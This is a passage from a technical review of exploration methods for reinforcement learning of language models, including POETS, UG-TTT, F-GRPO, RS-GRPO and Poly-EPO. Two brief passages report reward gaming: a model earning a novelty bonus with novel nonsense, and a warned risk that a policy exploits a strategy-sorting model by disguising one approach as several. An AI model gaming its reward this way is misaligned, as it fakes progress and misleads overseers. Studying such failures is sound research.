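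The training results are nonetheless good. Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. RepExp's pass@80 matched GRPO's pass@256, with about a third as many samples. Across three test sets, GRPO needed 3.2 to 13.4 times as many samples as RepExp to reach the same result. For large $k$, GRPO's pass@k fell below the untrained model's, while RepExp's mostly did not.

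The "unlikeliness" method, however, came close to RepExp without using any features. It scales rewards so that responses with a low probability under the current policy receive more. On AIME 2024 it was slightly ahead of RepExp up to $k = 64$ and behind after that. Tuyls and colleagues also found that RepExp's responses were less probable under the untrained model than GRPO's. They interpret this as a sign that the model discovers new behavior, although low probability alone doesn't show that a response is useful or that its reward was uncertain.

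### Bootstrapped policies as a Thompson sampler

An ensemble can keep the memory that RepExp throws away, because each member's weights reflect all its earlier training. POETS, from Menet and colleagues, uses policies as ensemble members and relies on the identity that turns each policy into an implicit reward function. Writing $\hat r_\pi$ for the implicit reward and a bar for the average over a group of responses, each member minimizes

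$$\Big(\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big] - \big[\hat r_\pi(y) - \bar{\hat r}_\pi\big]\Big)^2.$$

The constant $\log Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. Menet and colleagues show that the average gradient of this loss is the GRPO update with a KL penalty, up to a scaling factor. An ordinary GRPO run is therefore a POETS ensemble with one member.

The members differ because they train on differently weighted data. For each new response, POETS draws a separate weight for every member from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which approximates the ordinary bootstrap. To write a response, POETS picks a member at random and uses it from start to finish, as Thompson sampling requires.

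Each member has its own LoRA adapter on the model's final layer, and all members share the rest of the network, which is trained on data from every member. On Qwen3-8B, 16 members took 7.7% more time per round and used 16.8% more memory than a single policy. The training step took 26% longer, but writing responses took no longer because only one member writes each response. Eight members performed about as well as 16 and added 3.6% to the total time.

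For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with a reward of 1 or 0. POETS learned faster than GRPO, most clearly when training repeated the same problems or reused the last four batches of responses, conditions in which GRPO overfitted. For programming, they trained on the public tests of 175 contest problems, which average fewer than three such tests each, and evaluated on about 37 hidden tests per problem. The POETS programs also improved on the hidden tests, whereas GRPO's improved mainly on the public ones. But the GRPO baseline in this experiment had an additional fast-learning adapter on its final layer, to match the POETS design. The result therefore shows that an ensemble makes such an adapter less prone to overfitting, but not how POETS compares with standard GRPO.

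The discovery tasks ask for a single excellent solution. In protein search, quantum circuit design and the refinement of a text toward an unknown target, POETS was the only method that was consistently among the most efficient, averaged over 25 runs. It was not the best everywhere. On quantum circuits, classical evolutionary algorithms with hand-designed mutations overtook all the language model methods by 8,000 evaluations. On a bin-packing task, where the model writes programs that pack items into as few bins as possible, the results after 4,000 evaluations were as follows, in percent of excess bins:

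| Method | Training distribution | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.05 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.19 |
| POETS | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |

POETS did no better than GRPO on the training problems, within the margins of error, but its programs generalized better to larger problems. This pattern, like the one in programming, suggests that the ensemble reduces overfitting. Averaging over the ensemble's members can reduce overfitting even if their disagreement doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

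### How close POETS comes to a posterior

Menet and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling with a KL penalty has regret of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ observations can reveal about the reward. The theorem assumes a normal prior over rewards and draws from the exact posterior. They state that the theorem is not a guarantee for POETS, and they leave the error of the bootstrapped ensemble as an open problem.

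That error is likely to be large at the start of training. An exact posterior is widest before any data arrive, but all 16 members begin as the same policy because their adapters start at zero. The bootstrap also adds no disagreement about problems where every response has failed, and these problems need exploration most.

The learning rate of the adapters also controls how much the members differ. Menet and colleagues measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled so that 0 means identical policies and 1 means that the member can always be identified from its response. They recommend a learning rate that raises the divergence to nearly 1 within the first 5% of training and then lets it decline slowly. Such a tuned schedule may work well, but the tuning then determines how large the uncertainty appears. A high value is also easy to reach with long texts. Identifying one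 of 16 members takes 4 bits, or an average of 0.002 bits per token over 2,000 tokens, so small, consistent differences in wording could be enough.

Menet and colleagues checked the ensemble's uncertainty directly on three molecular design tasks, using a small model of 47 million parameters. The variance of the members' implicit rewards had correlations of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 with the squared error of the average reward. They prove that even a perfectly calibrated ensemble with normal errors cannot exceed $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$, because individual errors are random, and they describe their result as near-optimal.

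The variance is clearly informative, but this check cannot show that it has the right size. A correlation stays the same if every variance is 100 times too small. Nor is 0.577 the score of every perfect ensemble. If $m$ is the average predicted variance and $s$ the standard deviation of those variances, perfect calibration gives a correlation of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{3s^2 + 2m^2}},$$

which approaches 0.577 only when $s$ is much larger than $m$. For $s = m$ it is 0.447, so the measured values could belong to a perfect ensemble or to one with the wrong scale. For Thompson sampling the scale matters a great deal, because it determines how often the learner tries an uncertain action. An interval coverage test would detect a wrong scale, and so far the evidence comes from molecules, not from mathematics or code.

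### Adapters that collapse, and a term that keeps them apart

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit bonus for disagreement. Its method, UG-TTT, trains a model on one open-ended problem while searching for the best solution, so only the highest reward counts. It attaches five LoRA adapters to a frozen Qwen3-8B. The adapters take turns generating programs, and all five then score every token of every program. UG-TTT computes the mutual information between the next token and the choice of adapter, and averages it over the 7% of tokens where it is highest, since most tokens in a program are routine. It standardizes these averages within each group of eight programs and adds a multiple of them to the scores that drive training.

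In early runs, the disagreement disappeared within two to three epochs. All five adapters trained on the same programs with the same scores, without the resampling that separates the members of POETS. Riaz and colleagues therefore added a regularizer that rewards differences between the adapters' weights. Each adapter's matrix $A$ determines which input directions the adapter uses. The regularizer stacks the five matrices and maximizes the nuclear norm of the result, which is the sum of its singular values. For two adapters that each use one direction, given by a vector of length 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ if the directions are the same and 2 if they are perpendicular.

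The four tasks were two autocorrelation inequalities, the packing of 26 circles into a square, and a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets. The table gives the best reward and the final variety of correct programs, measured as entropy over algorithm families.

| Task | Best reward, one adapter | Best reward, UG-TTT | Variety, one adapter (bits) | Variety, UG-TTT (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
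| Autocorrelation 1 | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Autocorrelation 2 | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Erdős overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

The best reward rose by 0.2% to 0.4% on three of the four tasks. Small gains can matter on such problems, and the circle packing result matched the baseline method's best published result using 384 programs instead of 25,600. But each figure comes from a single run. A setting that cuts off some responses early also changed the second autocorrelation result from 0.8563 to 0.8415, almost five times the gain over the baseline. Riaz and colleagues chose this setting separately for each task after comparing both options on two of them.

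The increase in program variety is a more convincing result, because it was clear on every task. On the first autocorrelation problem, 18 of the 30 best programs used an idea that appeared in only one of the baseline's best 30.

### Whether forced disagreement still measures ignorance

The nuclear norm depends only on the weights, so it pushes the adapters apart however many similar programs the model has trained on. Suppose two ensemble members estimate an action's reward by minimizing their average squared error, and an extra term with weight $\mu$ rewards the distance between their estimates. One estimate settles $\mu/2$ above the observed average and the other $\mu/2$ below it, and the gap stays at $\mu$ regardless of the number of observations. If the loss were instead a sum over all observations, the gap after $n$ of them would be $\mu/n$. UG-TTT resembles the first case because it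 computes its loss from the latest batch and keeps the regularizer's weight constant.

Some training terms that keep ensemble members apart are justified. *RewardUQ*, for example, pulls each member toward its random starting weights. In linear models, a counterpart of this pull gives exact posterior draws, because the starting points come from a prior and the data outweigh the pull as they accumulate. Nobody has derived the nuclear norm from a prior in this way. It could still produce useful uncertainty if training made the adapters agree on familiar tokens and left them free to differ elsewhere, but this would need to be measured.

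In the circle-packing run, the average mutual information at the end was 0.022 with the regularizer and 0.0000066 without it. Riaz and colleagues present the higher value as a success, and it does show that the adapters have not collapsed. But a good uncertainty estimate should also decrease for programs the model has learned about, and an average over all programs cannot show whether it does.

Standardizing the bonus within each group gives it the same spread whether the adapters disagree a lot or hardly at all, so exploration doesn't fade as uncertainty is resolved. It also makes the one ablation hard to interpret. That run removed the regularizer on circle packing and reached only 2.6302, the same as the baseline. Riaz and colleagues say the bonus fell to zero, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning. But by their formula the bonus is zero only if all eight values are exactly equal, and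 even differences of a few millionths produce a full-sized bonus, so the run may have been rewarding numerical noise. The published tables also contain no run with the regularizer but without the bonus, so the gain could come entirely from having five adapters that write different programs.

UG-TTT also gives no exploration signal while every attempt fails, because it discards groups in which all programs earn the same reward.

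### Comparisons with equal amounts of training

No published study seems to compare all four methods with equal compute. The closest is *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026), which tests several bonuses of the same types. The baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, trained for 300 steps with 64 responses each. One version adds a random network distillation bonus to the reward. Another, called ExpDis, trains a separate explorer with the bonus for 200 steps. It then trains a student model on up to 500 of the explorer's shortest correct solutions, and the student trains for the remaining 100 steps without any bonus. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

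| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

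Adding the bonus directly made responses more varied but slightly lowered both measures for all three models. It also reduced scores on general knowledge tests to below those of the untrained model. This is the clearest evidence that variety can increase without improving success. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, gave 9.4 different answers per problem instead of 8.5 but solved no more problems.

ExpDis did much better, and the type of bonus mattered little. With one round on Qwen3-1.7B, average pass@1 was 48.9% with random network distillation, 48.1% with an elliptical bonus, and 47.4% with a bonus for distance from the nearest past solutions. The elliptical version kept its matrix across batches, so it had the memory that RepExp lacks, but there was no version without memory to compare it with.

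Punjwani and Goldblum gave these bonuses only to responses that had already passed the check, so none of the bonuses measured uncertainty about the reward. When they gave the bonus to all responses, training became unstable, because the model could get it by writing novel nonsense. ExpDis therefore shows that varied correct solutions are good training material. It is uncertain how much novelty contributed, because the tables include no explorer trained without a bonus. Much of the gain might come from learning from short correct solutions and then training further.

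Other recent comparisons are narrower. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tested DIVER, which rewards differences in meaning between responses, and found only a small improvement over GRPO. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), ordinary training made a net four more problems solvable for a model that searches for information, while training with a novelty bonus added only one. The two runs used different amounts of compute, and the paper calls the result indicative.

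*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) reports the result most favorable to posterior sampling. Its method, 3PO, draws whole policies from an approximate posterior over the weights. All versions of 3PO learned faster than GRPO, and two were the only methods tested that consistently produced fewer malformed or incorrect responses. Methods that added undirected randomness to the choice of actions did not improve on GRPO in this respect. These results agree with the theory of Thompson sampling but do not establish that the posterior was accurate.

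### Controls that would separate uncertainty from diversity

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) groups correct solutions by procedure and gives more credit to rare procedures. It also includes the kind of control that the other studies need, applying the same method with solutions assigned to groups at random. Random grouping improved pass@k for large $k$. Grouping by procedure beat random grouping by only 0.2 percentage points at pass@1, but by 3.3 points at pass@128. Part of the benefit therefore came from redistributing credit at all, and the rest from grouping by procedure.

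The same idea applies to any exploration bonus. A researcher can compute the bonuses and then shuffle them among the responses in each group, which preserves their size and spread but breaks their link to particular responses. If the shuffled version does as well, the features or the ensemble contributed nothing. If it does worse, the bonus contains useful information, though this may still be about variety among the responses.

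Separating the effect of variety from the effect of evidence requires a comparison with a bonus that measures variety equally well but has no access to the evidence. For RepExp, this means comparing the current version with one that uses a fixed projection and frozen features, keeps the matrix from earlier batches, and adds the bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Both versions would measure the same differences within a group, but only the second would detect that a type of response is no longer new.

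The natural control for POETS is an ensemble whose members all train on the same data but are kept as diverse as bootstrapping makes them by some other means. Menet and colleagues removed the bootstrap, but diversity fell, so their test changed both the source and the amount of disagreement. UG-TTT needs one run that keeps the regularizer and drops the bonus, and another that replaces the mutual information with the average entropy of the adapters, which does not measure their disagreement.

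Checks that pass or fail at random would make these experiments more informative, because deterministic checks don't show whether a learner can distinguish chance from ignorance. If some programming problems had tests that failed half the time whatever the program did, a learner guided by epistemic uncertainty would explore those problems at first and then stop, while one that seeks variety would continue, as with the coin prompt.

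Pass@k for large $k$ rises with the variety of responses almost by construction, so it is not enough on its own to evaluate exploration. The number of training problems solved for the first time, per response drawn, is closer to what exploration is meant to achieve. This measure is most informative on problems that sampling alone is unlikely to solve. Song and colleagues assembled such a set from problems that the untrained model failed in all 512 attempts.

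## What published training runs do instead

The bonuses and ensembles in the previous section are additions to a standard training run. In published recipes, exploration comes mostly from sampling, and a few settings keep the sampled responses from becoming too similar.

### Settings in recent reports

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one of the largest such runs. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain, using GRPO with domain-specific prompts and rewards and settings close to those of its earlier models. For R1 (2025), it sampled 16 responses per prompt and used a very weak KL penalty. A single student model then learns from all the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. Distillation replaced an earlier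 stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek now has the policy itself judge responses against written criteria, instead of training a reward model that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its answers. Reward heads and last-layer Laplace approximations are designed for models that output a score, so they would need changes to fit this design.

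In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which a trillion-parameter model learns from real and synthetic environments. Moonshot starts with a high sampling temperature and lowers it during training. The sampler divides each token's log-probability by the temperature before sampling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the less likely one has a probability of about 0.14 at temperature 1.2 and 0.025 at temperature 0.6.

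Smaller projects list their settings in more detail. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains a model to search document collections, samples five responses per prompt at temperature 1 to encourage varied tool use. It uses no KL penalty or entropy bonus. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while it reasons, also samples at temperature 1 but keeps the KL penalty.

None of these settings estimates epistemic uncertainty. GRPO doesn't either, as Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*. The companies may still use such an estimate, because a technical report covers only what its publisher chooses to disclose.

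### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse is the extreme form of the loss of variety described in the previous section. The policy puts almost all its probability on a few responses, so all the responses to a prompt tend to get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from them when they do.

Part of the cause is that training favors responses that are already common. If a policy chooses from a fixed list of responses, an average gradient step changes the log-weight of response $i$ by

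$$\alpha\,p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward, $\bar r$ the policy's average reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities of the correct responses are 0.50 and 0.11 after one step, and 0.79 and 0.09 after six. The second response is always correct, yet it ends up less likely than it was at the start.

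Several common adjustments counter this. One changes the clipping rule that limits each update. The rule usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore reach only 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 is hardly restricted, since no probability can exceed 1. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise more in each update.

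DAPO also drops prompts during training when all responses to them pass or all fail. This keeps the training signal strong as more prompts become easy, but the model gets no direct signal from problems it never solves.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, so it encourages random answers to both the coin prompt and the village prompt. A KL penalty preserves variety indirectly, by holding the policy near a reference policy that is usually more varied. Dropping the penalty saves the compute needed to run the reference policy and lets the new policy move further from it, but also removes this protection against losing variety.

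Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) compared some of these adjustments in *F-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with eight responses per prompt and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and three other tests on science questions, instruction following and logic puzzles. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@256, in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.9 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 70.7 |
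| GRPO | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 / 69.2 | 16.4 / 57.9 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 37.8 / 69.5 | 18.7 / 59.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.2 / 72.0 | 19.4 / 60.0 |

On mathematics, a lower learning rate worked about as well as the entropy bonus. Much of the bonus's benefit there may therefore come from changing the policy more slowly. The KL penalty preserved the most variety, with almost no loss in pass@1.

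### New solutions or likelier ones

The table also shows that GRPO more than triples the starting model's pass@1 on mathematics but lowers its pass@256. This pattern underlies a dispute about what this kind of training achieves. Yue and colleagues reported the same reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) and concluded that training mainly raises the probability of solutions the starting model could already produce.

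The reversal can arise when training makes a model much better at some problems but almost unable to solve others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the other, average pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to about 51%.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also report the reversal in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. GRPO lowered the average pass@32 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six mathematics tests from 27.9% to 21.0%. But it raised that of Qwen3-4B-Base from 38.4% to 48.1%, so the result depends on the model and on $k$.

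The main reply comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with a KL penalty and a reference policy that they periodically replaced with the current policy. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. *BroRL* (2025) instead increases the number of responses per prompt. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) cites Cursor's *Composer 2* report as evidence that training can extend reasoning to new tasks. The study of search agents described earlier found a net gain of only four problems.

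Both sides may be right, because the word "new" has no precise meaning here. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so training cannot produce a response that was impossible before. If the starting model gives correct solutions to a problem a total probability of one in a million, 1,024 samples have a 0.1% chance of including one. If training then raises that probability to 10%, the problem would count as newly solved on a pass@1024 test, even though the starting model could in principle have solved it.

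GRPO cannot learn directly from a solution this rare, because it will almost never sample one. But practice on easier problems may improve the model's general skills, which would make solutions to harder problems common enough to sample. This could explain why models solve some problems after longer training that they don't solve after shorter training.

Pass@k also has two weaknesses as evidence. It is an average over problems, so it can stay flat while a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others. And for large $k$, a model can get credit for a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the starting models' success at large $k$ may therefore come from guesses instead of sound reasoning.

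### Giving hard problems more weight

Some methods preserve variety without estimating uncertainty or adding a bonus. Plyusov and colleagues start from the observation that a group of responses can contain both right and wrong answers, and so change the policy, without containing any example of a rare correct solution. If a response is correct with probability $\mu$, and belongs to the rare correct kind with probability $q$, this happens in a group of $N$ responses with probability

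$$(1-q)^N - (\mu-q)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that the group contains no rare solution. The other two subtract the cases where all responses are correct or all are wrong, since GRPO then makes no update. Small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include the rare solution, so an update without the rare solution is most likely at intermediate group sizes. The table gives this probability for $\mu = 0.5$ and $q = 0.02$, next to Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics results after training with each group size.

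| Group size | Rare solution missed (example) | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The measured pass@256 is lowest where the example's risk is highest. This comparison is only rough, because $\mu$ and $q$ differ between prompts and change during training.

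F-GRPO reduces the weight of prompts that the model already solves often. It multiplies each response's score by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the share of responses to the prompt that are correct and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. If 1 of 8 responses is correct, the factor is 0.94, and if 7 are correct, it is 0.35. With eight responses per prompt, this raised pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. Plain GRPO with 32 responses per prompt did about as well. Across three models and three training algorithms, the average gain in pass@256 on mathematics was 3.9 points.

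Smaller updates might account for most of F-GRPO's 6.2-point gain in pass@256 on Qwen2.5-7B, since lowering the learning rate to match F-GRPO's average update size gained 5.1 points. On the other tests, however, the lower learning rate raised pass@256 by only 2.0 points, while F-GRPO raised it by 7.4. On mathematics, F-GRPO only returned the model's pass@256 to its level before training, so this result shows less forgetting rather than the discovery of new solutions.

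Risk-sensitive GRPO (RS-GRPO), the method of Jiang and colleagues, changes the objective. Instead of the average reward, it maximizes

$$\frac1\omega\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{\omega r(y)}\big],$$

which approaches the average reward as $\omega$ goes to zero and the highest possible reward as $\omega$ grows. Each response then gets the score

$$A(y) = \frac1\omega\left(\frac{e^{\omega r(y)}}{\text{group average of } e^{\omega r}} - 1\right).$$

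Jiang and colleagues show the effect in a bandit with 100 actions. The policy starts out concentrated on an action that earns 0.6, while a distant one earns 1.0. With ordinary training, it stays at 0.6, but with $\omega \ge 4$ it finds the better action. Very large values of $\omega$ slow learning, and Jiang and colleagues recommend $\omega = 2$ for language models.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, RS-GRPO, like F-GRPO, gives more weight to hard problems but gives all correct responses in a group the same score, however common or rare they are. The scores in a group sum to zero with or without the exponential, so with only two reward values, the exponential changes the scores' overall size but not their ratios. With $\omega = 2$ and 16 responses, the scores are 2.3 times as large as the plain difference from the average if one response is correct, and 0.46 times as large if 15 are.

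These are the average results on the six tests for three of the models, as pass@1 and pass@32 in percent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

For these models, RS-GRPO also stayed ahead of the starting model at large $k$, where GRPO fell behind. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it did better than GRPO but worse than the starting model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policies for those two models are too far from where training starts.

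### Scoring responses as a set

Poly-EPO, the method of Orney and colleagues, also distinguishes between responses in the same group. A second language model sorts the responses to each prompt by reasoning strategy. The algorithm forms smaller sets from the group and scores each set by multiplying its average reward by its diversity. Diversity is the number of different strategies in the set divided by the number of responses. A response's score is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

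Under this rule, a wrong answer can gain probability. Suppose three of four responses are correct and use the same strategy, and the fourth is wrong and uses a different one. The set of three correct responses scores $1 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.33$. Each set that includes the wrong response scores $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 \approx 0.44$. The wrong response therefore gets a score of about +0.03, and the correct ones get about −0.01 each.

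Orney and colleagues call this optimism because it encourages a model to keep developing an approach that has not yet worked. However, like RepExp's bonus, the score does not depend on how often the approach has failed before. If every response to a prompt fails, the average reward of every set is zero, so all scores are zero. F-GRPO and RS-GRPO also give no signal in that case.

Orney and colleagues used Poly-EPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. They report pass@k gains of up to 20%, while the base model overtook the GRPO-trained model at as few as 32 attempts. A version of GRPO that sorted strategies the same way but added diversity to the reward as a bonus lost as much variety on new problems as GRPO did. This suggests that how diversity enters the objective matters, not just whether the algorithm measures it. In two artificial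 tasks with unlimited correct strategies, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many as GRPO did. Orney and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to exploit the model that sorts the strategies, for example by making the same approach look different.

### When good answers are common

Overman and Bayati offer an explanation for why training can succeed without an uncertainty estimate. They study a bandit with $m$ actions, each with its own unknown probability of success. Their main assumption is that good actions are plentiful, meaning the share of actions with a success rate above $1-\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10% of actions succeed more than 90% of the time.

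The learner tries every action once. After that, it picks action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta_t \hat r_i}$, where $\hat r_i$ is the action's average reward so far and $\eta_t$ grows slowly over time, making the choice less random. The rule ignores how many trials each average rests on, but Overman and Bayati prove that with $m$ actions its expected regret over $T$ rounds is of order $m + T/m$, up to logarithmic factors. When $m$ is about $\sqrt T$, this is of order $\sqrt T$, which is close to the best possible. Regret stays low because many actions have averages near the top, so when the learner doesn't pick the action with the highest average, it usually picks another good one.

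With few actions, the same rule can do much worse than Thompson sampling. In simulations with 20 actions and 50,000 rounds, its average regret was 604, compared with 102 for Thompson sampling and 1,056 for a greedy learner. With 400 actions and 5,000 rounds, its regret was slightly lower than Thompson sampling's, at 398 compared with 444.

A language model also starts with estimates of which responses are good. When Overman and Bayati gave the learner an accurate initial estimate for every action and let it skip the first round of trials, its regret with 400 actions fell to about 9. Even with very noisy initial estimates, this version beat Thompson sampling by a wide margin with 2,000 actions, though it lost with 20. But with 20 actions, a variant that weighted its choices toward noisy initial estimates, much as a KL penalty does, had twice the regret of the plain rule.

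For language models, this suggests that if the starting model solves a problem reasonably often, reinforcing the successes may be enough. Overman and Bayati call the connection to GRPO a structural analogy, not a formal result. Their model has no prompts, and trying one action reveals nothing about another, whereas what a language model learns from one response carries over to similar ones.

The argument also fails when good answers are rare. In one simulation with 50 actions, Overman and Bayati reduced the share of actions with success rates above 90% from about half to one in 100,000, and the greedy learner's regret rose from 43 to 389. Regret understates the failure for a language model because it compares the learner with the best of its $m$ actions. If none of them is any good, the learner can have almost no regret without ever solving the problem. Exploration matters most when base-model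 coverage is poor, but reweighting cannot help with a solution that the model never samples.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI models solved several major open problems in mathematics. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) discusses AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

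The proofs are public, and the proof checker Lean can verify the main results. But a finished proof contains only the approach that worked. There seems to be no public account of how many attempts the models made, how they chose what to try next, or whether they used an estimate of their own uncertainty. If promising steps were common, large-scale sampling with a reliable check could have been enough to find the proofs, even though the complete proofs were new. The results also don't settle the dispute about training, because a starting model may already have assigned each step a reasonable probability while assigning the whole proof almost none.
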